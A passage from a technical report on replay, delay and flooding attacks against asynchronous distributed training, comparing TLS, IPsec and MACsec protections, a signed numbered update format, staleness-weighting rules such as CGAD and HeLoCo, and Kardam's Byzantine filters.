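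| Packet that arrives next | Receiver's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 990, for the first time | Accept | Inside the window and not on the list |
| 990, again | Reject | Already on the list |
| 936, for the first time | Reject | Left of the window |
| 1,200, for the first time | Accept | Right of the window, which moves to 1,137–1,200 |

After the last packet, the receiver rejects packets 1,001 to 1,136 even though it has never seen them. An attacker can therefore make the receiver drop those packets by delaying them until 1,200 has passed. If the packets carry TCP traffic, TCP resends the missing data in packets with new numbers, so the attack slows the update but doesn't corrupt it.

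The receiver moves the window only after verifying a packet. Otherwise anyone could forge a packet with a very high sequence number, and the receiver would reject all the genuine ones.

At 5 gigabits per second and 1,500 bytes per packet, a window of 64 packets covers only about 0.15 milliseconds of traffic. Kent recommends larger windows for faster links but gives no sizes for very fast ones. Receivers may switch the replay check off. An IETF draft for an enhanced version of ESP generally advises against this, except for traffic with many recipients or where a higher-level protocol already rejects replays.

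MACsec protects Ethernet frames on a single link, such as the one between two switches. With replay protection on, the receiver discards any frame whose number is below the next expected number minus the window size (Seaman, *The XPN recovery algorithm*). A window of 0 enforces strict order. The rule as Seaman describes it doesn't check whether a frame has already been received, so with a larger window, a copy that arrives quickly enough could pass.

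MACsec limits delay more tightly than TLS or IPsec. The sender can regularly tell the receiver the lowest frame number it should still accept, and Seaman says frames should be delayed by no more than two seconds. An attacker could block these notices along with the data, so the limit holds only if the receiver treats missing notices as a failure.

PSP, an encryption protocol that Google designed for network hardware, leaves replay protection to the protocol it carries, according to a Google engineer's slides, *PSP security protocol* (netdevconf, 2024). The receiving hardware stores nothing for each connection, so that it can handle more than ten million connections. An IPsec-style replay window would require memory for each one.

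When PSP carries TCP, a copied packet has a sequence number that the receiver has already passed, so TCP discards it. TCP's sequence numbers repeat after about 4.3 gigabytes, which takes seven seconds at 5 gigabits per second. A timestamp check called PAWS lets TCP recognise packets from an earlier cycle.

Linux currently supports PSP only for TCP connections, which start unprotected and then switch to PSP. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* warns that an attacker could alter the TCP sequence numbers before the switch to delete the beginning of the protected stream. To detect this, the application can send a message that marks where protection starts.

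### Early data in TLS

TLS 1.3 has one mode in which an attacker can replay data. A client that has connected to a server before can send "early data" with its first message, which saves a network round trip. The server has not yet contributed anything new to the encryption keys, so a copy of that message looks as valid as the original.

Rescorla describes three checks for early data:

- **Single-use tickets:** The client presents a ticket from its earlier connection, and the server deletes that ticket from its database after one use.
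- **Recording:** The server remembers the opening messages it received within a recent period and rejects repeats.
- **Freshness checks:** The server estimates when the client sent its opening message and refuses early data if that was too long ago.

A freshness check alone is not enough. For clients on the internet, it must allow about ten seconds for clock errors and network delays, and a fast server could receive billions of copies of a message in that time. The check also covers only the opening message, so the rest of the early data may arrive much later.

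The other two checks depend on records shared by all of a server's machines. If a server runs on eight machines that keep separate records, each could accept the same early data once, giving eight copies of an update. A machine that has just restarted has no records, so Rescorla recommends that it refuse early data until its recording period falls entirely after the restart.

Training runs have little reason to use this mode, because the fraction of a second it saves is negligible when workers compute for many minutes between exchanges. TLS software must leave early data off unless an application enables it.

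### Where the link's protection ends

An on-path attacker can still cause a replay over an ordinary TLS connection by making an honest worker send its update twice:

1. The worker sends an update, and the server applies it.
2. The attacker blocks the server's acknowledgement and breaks the connection.
3. The worker assumes that the update was lost, opens a new connection and sends it again.
4. The new connection has new keys and starts its count from zero, so TLS accepts the records and the server applies the update a second time.

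The attacker needs no keys and can repeat this for as long as the worker keeps retrying. Rescorla points out that TLS cannot prevent such duplicates, so any application that retries has to detect them itself.

A similar gap arises when a worker uploads its update to a storage service and the server downloads it later, because the upload and download use separate connections. TLS protects each connection but does not link them. A compromised storage service could answer a request for today's update with last week's file, and the download would pass every TLS check.

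A restart also erases the connection's count. Unless the server saved a list of the updates it applied, an update from before the restart looks new. IPsec has the same problem when operators install keys by hand, because the old key stays in use after a reboot. For replay protection with such keys, Kent requires the sender to keep its counter across reboots until someone replaces the key.

Packet numbers can't stop an attacker who controls a host where the secure connection ends. MACsec has more of these endpoints than TLS, since each switch along the path may remove the protection and reapply it for the next link.

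### A numbered training message

The worker can close these gaps by numbering and signing the update itself, so that the protection stays with the update through retries and storage. The format below illustrates how to apply the standards' rules to training, but it has not been tested experimentally.

| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Reusing an update from another run with the same keys |
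| Worker | Submitting one worker's signed message under another's name |
| Round | Moving an update to a later round |
| Fragment | Applying an update to the wrong part of the model |
| Counter | Applying the same update twice |
| Hash of the model version | Confusing two versions that have the same number |
| Hash of the update | Attaching a valid header to different contents |

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if even one bit of the data changes. The worker signs all the fields together:

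signature = Sign(key; run, worker, round, fragment, counter, H(model version), H(update)),

where H is the hash. If it signed the header and the update separately, a relay could combine today's header with last week's update, and both signatures would pass. In an asynchronous run without rounds, the number of the version that the server issued can replace the round number.

The model hash also limits how old the message can be, without the server having to trust the worker's clock. Nobody can know the hash of version 118 before that version exists, so a message that contains it must be newer than version 118.

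The server issues a new counter with each model version it sends out and records both. When a message arrives, it makes these checks in order:

1. The header names the current run, a known worker and an existing fragment.
2. The server has not yet accepted this counter from this worker.
3. The signature is valid.
4. The counter, round and model hash match the task that the server recorded.
5. The staleness is within the limit, and any deadline has not passed.
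6. The contents match the hash of the update.
7. The server marks the counter as used and applies the update in one indivisible operation.

The first two checks take little compute, so the server can discard most unwanted messages before it verifies a signature or downloads gigabytes of parameters. As in IPsec, the server must not change its records until the later checks succeed. Otherwise, an attacker could forge a header with worker B's next counter and make the server reject B's real update.

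The last step, in which the server applies the update and marks the counter, has to be indivisible because the server might crash partway through. If it had only applied the update, a retry would apply it again, and if it had only marked the counter, the update would be lost.

Suppose the model is at version 120 and the server accepts updates up to 4 versions stale. The server has issued version 118 to worker B with counter 42, and version 114 to worker C with counter 17. Three messages then arrive.

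| | B's update | A copy of B's update | C's delayed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 42 | 42 | 17 |
| Version issued | 118 | 118 | 114 |
| Version on arrival | 120 | 121 | 121 |
| Staleness | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Result | Accepted, and the model moves to version 121 | Rejected at check 2 | Rejected at check 5 |

The server needs both checks. The staleness limit alone would have accepted the copy, which has a staleness of 3, and the counter check alone would have accepted C's update, which has an unused counter.

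The copy may come from an attacker or from an honest worker that never received an acknowledgement. The server should therefore acknowledge it again without applying it, so that an honest worker stops retrying. The server has discarded C's work, so C needs a different response, such as a new model version and a new counter.

Messages from the server to the workers need the same protection. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, workers could use the step number sent with each fragment to reject old versions. In the published pseudo-code, the worker uses this number to track the progress of the whole run and decide when to stop, so an old broadcast could set back the worker's count as well as its parameters.

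### Which version did the worker use?

If a server uses the model version that each worker reports, a dishonest worker can easily evade any staleness rule by claiming a newer version. Suppose the model is at version 120 and the worker sends a gradient it computed on version 20, so the true staleness τ is 100. If the server divides each update by 1 + τ, this gradient should get about 1% of its normal weight. By claiming version 120, the worker gives it full weight. Any staleness weighting, including Kardam's, depends on the version number being correct.

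The server can avoid this by using its own record of the version it issued, but the worker may not have received that version. If an attacker blocks the download, an honest worker may still be training on version 94 when the record shows 118. The model hash in the worker's signed message reveals the difference. If the worker reports an older version than the one issued, the server can use the older version to calculate staleness, and if the worker reports a newer one, the server can reject the message.

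Decoupled DiLoCo relies on each worker to report its version and also the token and step counts that set its weight in a merge. A compromised worker can double its weight by halving its reported steps, or quadruple it by doubling its reported tokens, because the formula squares the token count. With four otherwise equal workers, quadrupling its weight raises its share of the merge from 25% to 57%. A signature doesn't help, because the worker signs the false counts itself. The server could set upper limits from its own records, since it knows when it last sent the fragment and roughly how fast each site can work.

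Even an accurate record of the issued version doesn't prove that the worker used it. A compromised worker can put the hash of version 118 in a new message with an old gradient, and all seven checks will pass. The checks show that the worker signed the message after version 118 existed, but not when or how it computed the gradient.

The server could keep the hashes of past updates and reject any update that appears again under a new counter. This would catch exact copies, including one worker's copy of another's update. But an attacker can change the hash completely by changing one parameter slightly.

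A stronger test is to repeat the computation, as in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. For a DiLoCo update, the checker would need the old model version, the worker's data and the state of its inner optimiser, and would have to repeat about 500 training steps. Checking one update in 20 would add about 5% to the computation. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the checker might have to accept small discrepancies instead of comparing hashes.

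### Returning to a checkpoint

Restarting a failed training run from a checkpoint can undo the protection that counters provide. Suppose the server saves a checkpoint when the last counter it accepted from worker B is 300, then accepts B's messages up to counter 312 before crashing. After the server restores the checkpoint, its last recorded counter for B is 300 again. Messages 301 to 312 would look new, and an attacker who had copied them from a relay could submit them again.

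The model hash stops some of them. The restarted run will soon produce a different version 1,010, so an update for the abandoned version 1,010 will have the wrong hash. But an update that B computed on version 1,000 still has the correct hash, because the restored model is identical. If the server issues counter 301 with version 1,000 again, B's old message could match the new task in every field.

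Storing the counters outside the checkpoint would block these messages. But the server's records would then still list updates 301 to 312 as applied, even though the rollback erased their effect. If B honestly sent that work again under the same counters, the server would reject it as a duplicate.

A better remedy is to add a run epoch to every signed message and change it after each rollback. Here an epoch is a stretch of the run between restarts, not a pass through the training data. If the old epoch was 3, the server starts epoch 4, sends the restored model to all workers, and rejects every message marked epoch 3. Counters can then safely restart from any value, but workers lose whatever they were computing when the server crashed. TLS and IPsec do much the same when they start a new connection with new keys, which makes packets from the old connection useless.

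If the server keeps the epoch number only in the checkpoint, a second crash can make old messages valid again. Suppose the checkpoint contains epoch 3, so the first restart moves to epoch 4. If the server crashes again and restores the same checkpoint, it returns to epoch 4 and accepts messages from the first epoch 4. To prevent this, the server can store the number separately or choose a long random value at each restart. Neither helps if an attacker controls the server's host, because that attacker can restore the old epoch along with the old model.

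Decoupled DiLoCo complicates this because it deliberately replays the messages saved in its checkpoints. The server could treat those messages as part of the saved state, processing each one once before accepting any messages from the network in the new epoch. It would still reject a copy that arrived over the network, because that copy would be labeled with the old epoch.

Workers can lose their counters too. If a worker chose its own numbers and then restored an old checkpoint, it might give a new update a number it had already used, and the server would reject a legitimate update. This is another reason for the server to issue the counters.

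### Deadlines and withheld messages

Runs that anyone can join need freshness rules even without an attacker on the network, because workers have an incentive to submit old work. Gauntlet, the system Lidin and colleagues used for their open run, combines an upload window with a check that workers' models are synchronised with the validator's. A worker can still upload old work within the window, and the synchronisation check detects this only if the worker's model has also fallen behind. Gauntlet's test on newly assigned data addresses the remaining case, in which a worker with a current model submits an update it computed earlier.

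An on-path attacker can also exploit an upload window by delaying an honest worker's upload until the window closes, so that the system excludes the update under its own rules. The staleness limit in the earlier example had the same weakness and discarded all of C's work. A tighter limit reduces the harm from stale updates but lets the attacker exclude a worker with a shorter delay, so the choice of deadline depends on how slow honest links can be.

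No cryptographic check can deliver a message that an attacker withholds. With signed acknowledgements, a worker can at least learn which of its updates the server accepted, and the server can detect missing messages from gaps in the counters. The operators can then try another network path or extend the deadline for that worker.

Hiding message sizes can make delays less selective. TLS lets applications pad their records, so every fragment in Decoupled DiLoCo could appear as large as the embedding. An attacker would then find it harder to tell which part of the model a message contained, but could still delay everything from one site. Rescorla warns that strong protection against traffic analysis is likely to reduce performance.

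Per-worker counters don't control the order in which updates from different workers arrive. If workers A and B both send valid messages, the server accepts them in either order. It could collect all updates for a round and apply them in a fixed order, but it would have to wait for them to arrive.

The table assumes that the server issues counters, records model versions and changes the run epoch after a rollback.

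| Attack | Secure channel with numbered packets | Signed training message and server records |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a packet on the same connection | Stops it in TLS, and in IPsec with replay protection on | Stops a duplicate update |
| Make a worker retry on a new connection | Does not stop it | Stops the second copy |
| Return an old update from storage | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Resend an update after a rollback | Does not stop it if the message comes from a relay | Stops it through the new run epoch |
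| Send an old model version to a worker | Stops an on-path attacker, but not a compromised relay | Stops it if the worker also checks version numbers |
| Reorder one worker's messages | Stops it in TLS, but IPsec allows it within the window | Stops it if the server accepts counters only in sequence |
| Reorder messages from different workers | Does not stop it | Does not stop it unless the server collects a full round first |
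| Delay an update within the limit | Does not stop it | Does not stop it, but limits its staleness |
| Delay an update past the limit | Does not stop it | Rejects the update, so its contribution is lost |
| Drop an update | Does not stop it | Can reveal the gap but not recover the update |
| Flood the server with new updates | Does not stop it | Limits each worker to the tasks it receives, though a fast worker may still get many |
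| Sign old content as new | Does not stop it | Stops exact copies if the server keeps past hashes, but not altered ones |

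## Does giving old updates less weight protect training?

Giving old updates less weight limits the damage each one can do, but it also lets an attacker weaken a site's influence only by delaying its messages. Staleness weighting multiplies every update by a factor that shrinks as the update's staleness τ grows. In the one-parameter example, a gradient computed at x = 8 arrived three changes late and pushed the model from 1 to −3. If the server divides each update by 1 + τ, that gradient's step is a quarter of the size and moves the model from 1 to 0.

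### The main weighting rules

The table gives the weight of an update under six rules. The last column gives the largest value that weight times staleness can reach.

| Rule | Weight | τ = 1 | τ = 4 | τ = 12 | Largest weight × τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 1/(1+τ) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Just under 1 |
| Polynomial (square root) | 1/(1+τ)^0.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.28 | No limit |
| Hinge | 1 up to τ = 4, then 1/(10(τ−4)+1) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 4 |
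| Exponential | e^(−0.2τ) | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Exponential with cosine gate | e^(−0.2τ) × ½(1+cos(πτ/32)), then 0 beyond τ = 32 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| Hard cutoff at 8 | 1 below τ = 8, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The last column matters because the error from staleness can grow in proportion to τ, and the weight multiplies that error. An attacker who wants one late update to do the most harm would therefore choose the delay at which weight times staleness peaks. Under the exponential rule, that delay is five changes, and holding the update longer makes it less harmful. Under the square-root rule, the product keeps growing and reaches about 10 at a staleness of 100.

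Reducing an update's weight quickly as it ages also limits replay, provided the server knows each copy's true age. Suppose an attacker sends an update, then resends it after each of the next 1,000 changes to the model. Together, the original and its copies count as much as 62 fresh updates under the square-root rule, 7.5 under the inverse rule and 5.5 under the exponential rule.

The polynomial and hinge rules come from FedAsync, an asynchronous method for federated learning that Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) introduced in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*. Workers send whole sets of parameters, and the server mixes each set into the shared model:

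x(t+1) = (1 − c·s(τ)) x(t) + c·s(τ) x_worker.

Here s(τ) is the weight and c is the share that a fresh set of parameters receives. In tests with 100 simulated devices and random staleness of up to 16, more staleness slowed training but did not ruin it. Weighting always did better than a constant share.

FedBuff (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*) uses the square-root rule but collects several updates, usually ten, before changing the model. This lowers staleness because the model changes less often. If an attacker holds an update while 100 others arrive, its staleness is about 10 instead of 100, and its weight is 0.30 instead of 0.10. Buffering therefore makes it harder to reduce a worker's weight through delay. Kardam, a defence against Byzantine workers, also weights updates by staleness, a method called dampening.

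### Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay

DiLoCo's usual outer optimiser, SGD with Nesterov momentum, gives a late outer gradient the same weight as a fresh one. In May 2026, Shah and Sun proposed replacing it with Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay, or CGAD. The server scales each outer gradient g according to its delay in rounds,

g′ = e^(−0.2τ) × ½(1 + cos(πτ/32)) × g,

and passes g′ to Adam. It discards anything more than 32 rounds old. The exponential reflects the declining value of old information. The cosine factor brings the weight smoothly to zero, so that very old updates can't distort Adam's running measure of gradient size and shrink later steps.

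Shah and Sun controlled the delay exactly by running simulated workers in turn on one processor and holding each outer gradient in a queue for a set number of rounds. In their main test, they trained a one-billion-parameter language model with two workers. The table shows the average final loss.

| Outer optimiser | No delay | 8 rounds late | 16 rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov, published settings | 9.70 | 241 | 319 |
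| CGAD, default settings | 7.48 | 9.94 | 7.44 |

A model that guesses uniformly among the 50,304 possible tokens has a loss of ln 50,304, or about 10.83. With delays of 8 and 16 rounds, Nesterov ended with losses far above this, while CGAD's losses stayed below it. But CGAD's loss of 9.94 is only slightly better than guessing, and its loss of 7.44 comes from a single run.

Much of the gap comes from momentum and large steps. Shah and Sun varied Nesterov's learning rate η and momentum μ at a delay of 8 rounds, and found that the final loss closely follows η/(1−μ). One outer gradient eventually moves the model by that multiple of the gradient's size.

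| Learning rate | Momentum | Total movement per outer gradient | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 7 | 297 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 43 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 7.56 |

The last row averages three runs and the others are single runs, so the first row differs from the average of 241. Plain SGD with small steps and no staleness weighting reached 7.56, better than CGAD with its default settings. After tuning, CGAD reached 7.20. An operator who expects long delays could get most of the benefit by removing momentum and lowering the learning rate. This fits the earlier result that longer delays require smaller steps.

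How fast the weight falls also mattered. In a test with a 10-million-parameter model and a delay of 16 rounds, Nesterov ended at a loss of 21.3 with the square-root rule and 10.0 with exponential weighting.

The gate's benefit is harder to explain when every worker is equally late. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying all the gradients by the same factor barely changes its steps. Yet in the same 10-million-parameter test, CGAD reached 7.57 and ungated Adam only 17.85. Shah and Sun's convergence proof covers a simplified version in which the weight multiplies the final step directly. They note that an adversary could slow training in this version by choosing delays that bring most weights close to zero.

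The runs were also short. Each worker in the one-billion-parameter test took 1,200 local steps, compared with about 64,000 in DiLoCo's main run. Shah and Sun also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, but for only 15 rounds, too few for an update delayed by 16 rounds to arrive. At that delay, all four staleness-aware methods finished at the same two losses, 11.64 and 11.75, so those models probably never received an update.

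Shah and Sun set the delays in advance or drew them at random, so no attacker adapted them to the run. All workers drew on the same data, so the tests could not show what happens when updates from a site with its own data get less weight. Both work at FLock.io, a company that builds decentralised AI and so has a commercial interest in making such training work.

### Using direction or sensitivity instead of age

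Two updates of the same age can differ greatly in usefulness. HeLoCo, which Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) introduced in *HeLoCo*, therefore looks at an update's direction. The server compares each weight matrix in an outer gradient with the matching part of the outer momentum, which records where the model has been heading. It calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and then applies one of three rules:

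- **0.2 or more:** The server leaves that part of the update unchanged.
- **From 0 to 0.2:** The server turns it towards the momentum but keeps its length.
- **Below 0:** The server shrinks the component that points against the momentum, by at most half.

If the momentum is (1, 0) and part of an update is (−3, 4), their cosine is −0.6. With the published settings, the server changes that part to about (−2.44, 4), removing 19% of the component that opposes the momentum and leaving the perpendicular component unchanged. HeLoCo also starts each worker from a prediction of what the model's parameters will soon be, so the worker's update is less out of date when it arrives.

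Al Asif and colleagues tested HeLoCo by training a 15-million-parameter model with five workers of very different speeds, each using text in a different language. HeLoCo's final average loss was 7.91, compared with 7.96 for an earlier method that also predicts the model's future position and 8.29 for Nesterov. HeLoCo's loss was lower than the earlier method's by 0.02 in English, the fastest worker's language, by 0.13 in German and by 0.24 in French. In a longer test where four of the five workers were 15 times slower than the fastest, HeLoCo reached a loss of 7.64, while synchronous training reached 6.62 on the same amount of text.

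HeLoCo doesn't give old updates less weight, so delay alone can't remove a site's influence. But the server's momentum mostly reflects the workers that report most often. Updates from a site with unusual data are more likely to point in a different direction from the momentum, and the server then turns them towards it.

In *FedPSA*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure staleness by how differently two models depend on their parameters. A parameter's sensitivity is how much the loss would change if it were set to zero. Each worker estimates these sensitivities on a small shared batch of data, which can be random noise, and compresses them into 16 numbers. The server compares these with the same numbers for its own model and gives similar models more weight, favoring them more strongly as training stabilizes. With the published settings, an update with a similarity of 0.5 gets 91% of the weight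 of a perfect match at the start, and this could fall to 37% near the end.

On CIFAR-10, with images divided very unevenly among 50 workers, FedPSA reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for FedBuff and 47.3% for FedAsync. For individual updates, however, the similarity score correlated only weakly (0.19) with agreement between the worker's gradient and the server's. The method also, by design, gives less weight to workers whose data differ from the rest, so a site with rare data could lose influence even when its messages arrive on time.

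### Silencing a site through its weight

Consider four sites that each send one update per round. Normally each has 25% of the total weight. An attacker delays one site's updates by eight rounds, and the server uses CGAD's weights. The delayed updates have a weight of

e^(−1.6) × ½(1 + cos(π/4)) = 0.17,

so the site's share falls to 0.17/3.17, or about 5%. The table shows its share under other rules and delays.

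| Rule | 4 rounds late | 8 rounds late | 16 rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Square root | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| Exponential | 13% | 6% | 1.3% |
| Exponential with cosine gate | 13% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Hard cutoff at 8 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that the site keeps working while its earlier messages are in transit. If it has to wait for each update to arrive before starting another, it contributes only once every nine rounds. With CGAD's weights, its share then falls below 1%.

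The lost weight matters most when the sites hold different data. Suppose a parameter's loss is lowest at 0 for three sites and at 4 for the fourth, and the losses have the same curvature. If every site has a weight of 1, the parameter settles at 1. If the fourth site's weight drops to 0.17, the parameter settles at about 0.2, close to the 0 it would reach without that site.

In this example, the weighting causes the bias, and the delay alone would not. Once the model stops changing, an old gradient is the same as a new one, so with a small enough learning rate, a server that applied the late updates at full weight would still settle at 1. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction, in that smaller steps for late updates reduce the error from staleness but not the bias from receiving updates from some workers more often than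 others.

In a DiLoCo-style run with 45-minute rounds, as in INTELLECT-1, an attacker must hold an update for six hours to delay it by eight rounds. A network connection would probably break long before then, so a compromised relay that stores updates is better suited to this attack than a router.

Al Asif and colleagues saw a worker's influence fall in a similar way without an attacker or any weighting by age. As they slowed one worker down, the model's loss on that worker's language rose. When most workers were very slow, the model began to forget the fast worker's language instead, but the average loss across all languages did not show the change.

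Weighting updates by age would have made the imbalance between workers much worse. In the first test, the English worker sent 58% of all updates, with an average staleness of 0.72, while the German worker sent about 6%, with an average staleness of 14.4. By update count alone, the English worker had about nine times as much influence as the German worker. At those average staleness values, CGAD's weights would have raised that to about 240 times.

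Flooding has the same effect and doesn't require access to anyone else's link. Suppose one of four workers sends 20 updates in the time the others take to send one each. That worker sends 87% of the updates. Each honest update is 22 changes old, so the inverse rule cuts its weight to about 4%, while the flooding worker's updates stay nearly fresh. The flooding worker's share of the total weight therefore rises to more than 99%.

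### Keeping what late updates contain

Several methods try to preserve unusual information in late updates. *FLeet* (2020) describes AdaSGD, which reduces the weight of stale gradients exponentially but raises it again for workers whose data are unlike what the model has already seen. This requires workers to share information about their data. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) avoids that by measuring how far a stale update lies from the average of the fresh ones. It gives more distant updates more weight, but always less than a fresh update. This cap limits what a malicious worker can gain by delaying its own updates, but it also prevents an honest site under a delay attack from fully recovering its influence.

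*Reviving Stale Updates* (Askin, Roth and colleagues, 2025) presents FedRevive, which makes up for the reduced weight by having the server generate artificial inputs and train the current model to imitate the predictions of recently received models on them. In simulations of 1,000 workers with different data, FedRevive reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Askin and colleagues removed the imitation step but kept the weighting, accuracy fell to 53.6%, below the 66.2% of FedBuff without staleness weighting. They left the other settings unchanged, so smaller steps may explain part of the drop. On handwritten characters, weighting alone did slightly better than FedBuff.

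Al Asif and colleagues also tried letting each worker choose the language that had received the least training so far. Slow workers then had much less effect on the balance between languages, because fast workers could train on the languages that had fallen behind. This would also weaken a delay attack, but only if the data can move between sites. It can't help if the reason a site joined the run is that its data must stay there.

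### False claims of freshness

Giving old updates less weight lets a worker gain influence by appearing fresh. If all four sites are eight rounds late, each has a weight of 0.17, or 25% of the total. If a compromised site then claims a delay of 0, its weight rises to 1 and its share to 66%. In FedAsync's published algorithm, the worker returns the version number along with its parameters, so it can fake its delay by changing that number. HeLoCo's server prevents this by keeping its own record of when it sent each worker a model.

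FedPSA replaces the version number with a measurement, but the worker makes the measurement itself. The worker has the shared model, the shared data and the compression method, so it can calculate the numbers for the model it received and send them with any update. If the server's model has changed little since the worker received its copy, the update will look almost perfectly fresh.

HeLoCo doesn't rely on a claim from the worker because the server compares each update directly with the momentum. A worker could still estimate the momentum from the difference between successive versions of the model, much as free-riders do when they recycle past updates. An update pointing in roughly the same direction as the momentum would pass unchanged, even if the worker had done no training.

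## How does Kardam work, and what gets past it?

Staleness weighting shrinks a harmful update but still lets it reach the model. Kardam adds two filters that decide whether the server applies an update at all. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues presented it as the first asynchronous SGD method that tolerates Byzantine workers in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (2018). Kardam assumes that at most f of the n workers are Byzantine. The operators must choose f in advance, but they don't need to know which workers are Byzantine.

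Published tests of Kardam use workers that send false gradients. None includes a replay or delay attack, so the account below of their effects is inferred from the published algorithm.

### The Lipschitz filter

When the loss is smooth, a small change to the model changes the gradient only slightly. Kardam therefore treats a gradient as suspicious if it differs sharply from the last one even though the model has barely changed.

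Each worker p calculates a coefficient from its two latest gradients:

K_p = ‖g_p − g_p′‖ / ‖x_p − x_p′‖.

Here g_p and g_p′ are the worker's current and previous gradients, and x_p and x_p′ are the model versions on which it computed them. The result is a rough estimate of the loss's curvature. When a gradient g arrives, the server calculates a similar ratio using the last gradient it applied and the last change to the model:

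C = ‖g − g_last‖ / ‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖.

The server accepts g only if C is no larger than the (n − f)/n quantile of the workers' coefficients. With ten workers and f = 3, this threshold is the seventh-smallest coefficient.

Byzantine workers can report any coefficient, but they can't push the threshold outside the range of honest values. With three Byzantine workers out of ten, the threshold is the seventh smallest coefficient. If all three report zero, that is the fourth smallest honest value. If they all report enormous values, it is the largest honest value.

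In the one-parameter example with a = 0.5, three fresh steps took x from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. The gradient equals x, so every honest worker's coefficient is 1, and the threshold is also 1. The last applied gradient was 2, which moved the model by 1.

| Gradient that arrives at x = 1 | Value | C | Server's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh gradient | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| Late gradient from x = 4 | 4 | 2 | Reject |
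| Late gradient from x = 8 | 8 | 6 | Reject |
| Copy of the last applied gradient | 2 | 0 | Accept |
| Fresh gradient multiplied by −10 | −10 | 12 | Reject |

The filter would therefore have stopped the late gradient that moved the model to −3. However, this example has no sampling error, which makes filtering much easier.

### The frequency filter

The server also keeps a list of the workers that sent the last 2f accepted gradients. When a new gradient passes the Lipschitz filter, the server adds its sender to the list, which then has 2f + 1 entries. If any f workers together account for more than f of those entries, the server rejects the gradient.

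In effect, this rule requires the last 2f + 1 accepted gradients to come from different workers. Any f workers on the list account for at least f entries, so they stay within the limit only if each appears exactly once. With f = 3, a worker whose gradient the server has just accepted must wait until the server has accepted gradients from six others.

The filter defends well against flooding. One worker can supply at most one in seven of the updates the server accepts, however many it sends. Three Byzantine workers can supply at most three in seven, or 43%, so honest workers always supply the majority.

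The filter can make workers take turns in a shuffled order. In a footnote, Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether this makes it too harsh for asynchronous training. Bouhata and colleagues call the filter too harsh.

### Dampening

Finally, the server applies a staleness weight Λ(τ), which equals 1 for a fresh gradient. Operators can choose the function, and the experiments include 1/(1+τ) and e^(−0.2τ).

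The convergence theorem pairs these weights with an adaptive learning rate. If the server collects m gradients before each change to the model, the rate is

η(t) = η × m / (sum of the m weights).

When the server applies each gradient on arrival, m is 1 and the sum is Λ(τ). The step is η/Λ(τ) × Λ(τ)g = ηg, so the weight cancels. A server that followed this rule exactly would apply even a very old gradient at full strength if it passed the filters. With a larger m, the weights only change each gradient's share of the batch. Dampening had a large effect in the experiments, so the weights presumably didn't cancel there.

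### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 gives the cost of the Lipschitz filter. The share of honest updates that pass lies between

(n − 2f)/(n − f) and (n − f)/n,

or between 57% and 70% with ten workers and f = 3. The upper limit applies when every worker is honest, because the filter still rejects the f workers with the highest coefficients. The lower limit applies when f Byzantine workers send gradients that have tiny coefficients and hardly change the model. These gradients pass, and the filter rejects f honest workers instead, leaving only four of the seven.

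Theorem 2 explains why Kardam needs a frequency filter. If message delays have no limit and the server may accept any number of gradients in a row from one worker, no SGD method can tolerate even one Byzantine worker. In the proof, the Byzantine worker is faster than all the others, so the server might receive only its gradients and follow them in any direction. Damaskinos and colleagues also argue that a method that worked under these conditions could solve a problem of getting computers to agree that researchers proved unsolvable in 1985.

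The frequency filter avoids this result by limiting how many gradients in a row the server accepts from one worker. But delays are still unlimited, so the server may wait indefinitely for a gradient it is allowed to accept, and an attacker who controls timing can use this to stop training.

Theorem 3 guarantees that, once training has run for long enough, the average of the accepted gradients points within an angle α of the true gradient. Here sin α is roughly the size of the sampling error divided by the length of the true gradient, so α is about 30 degrees if the error is half as long as the gradient. The theorem gives no limit when the error is longer than the gradient, which can easily happen with small batches or late in training.

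The proof also requires the learning rate to shrink towards zero and all honest workers to draw data from the same distribution. A site with unusual data can therefore lose its influence even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the loss is x²/2 for three sites and (x − 4)²/2 for a fourth. The fourth site's gradient always differs from the others' by 4. As the model's steps shrink, C for the fourth site's updates grows without limit, while every site's own coefficient stays at 1.

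As printed, Theorem 3 requires n > 3f + 1, which ten workers with f = 3 miss by one. The argument that training keeps going, given in the supplement to *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, needs only 2f + 1 honest workers, and this setting has exactly seven. The proof there also relies on a cap on the length of every step, which the main description of the algorithm omits.

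Another theorem bounds the average squared gradient length, but the bound includes a constant term, K²D², that more training doesn't reduce. K is the smoothness constant, and D limits the size of the parameters. If the best parameters also lie within D of zero, smoothness alone keeps the squared gradient length to at most 4K²D², so the theorem guarantees little about how good the final model will be.

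### The original experiments

Damaskinos and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They used ten workers and set f = 3, but all ten workers were honest in most tests. They simulated staleness with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4.

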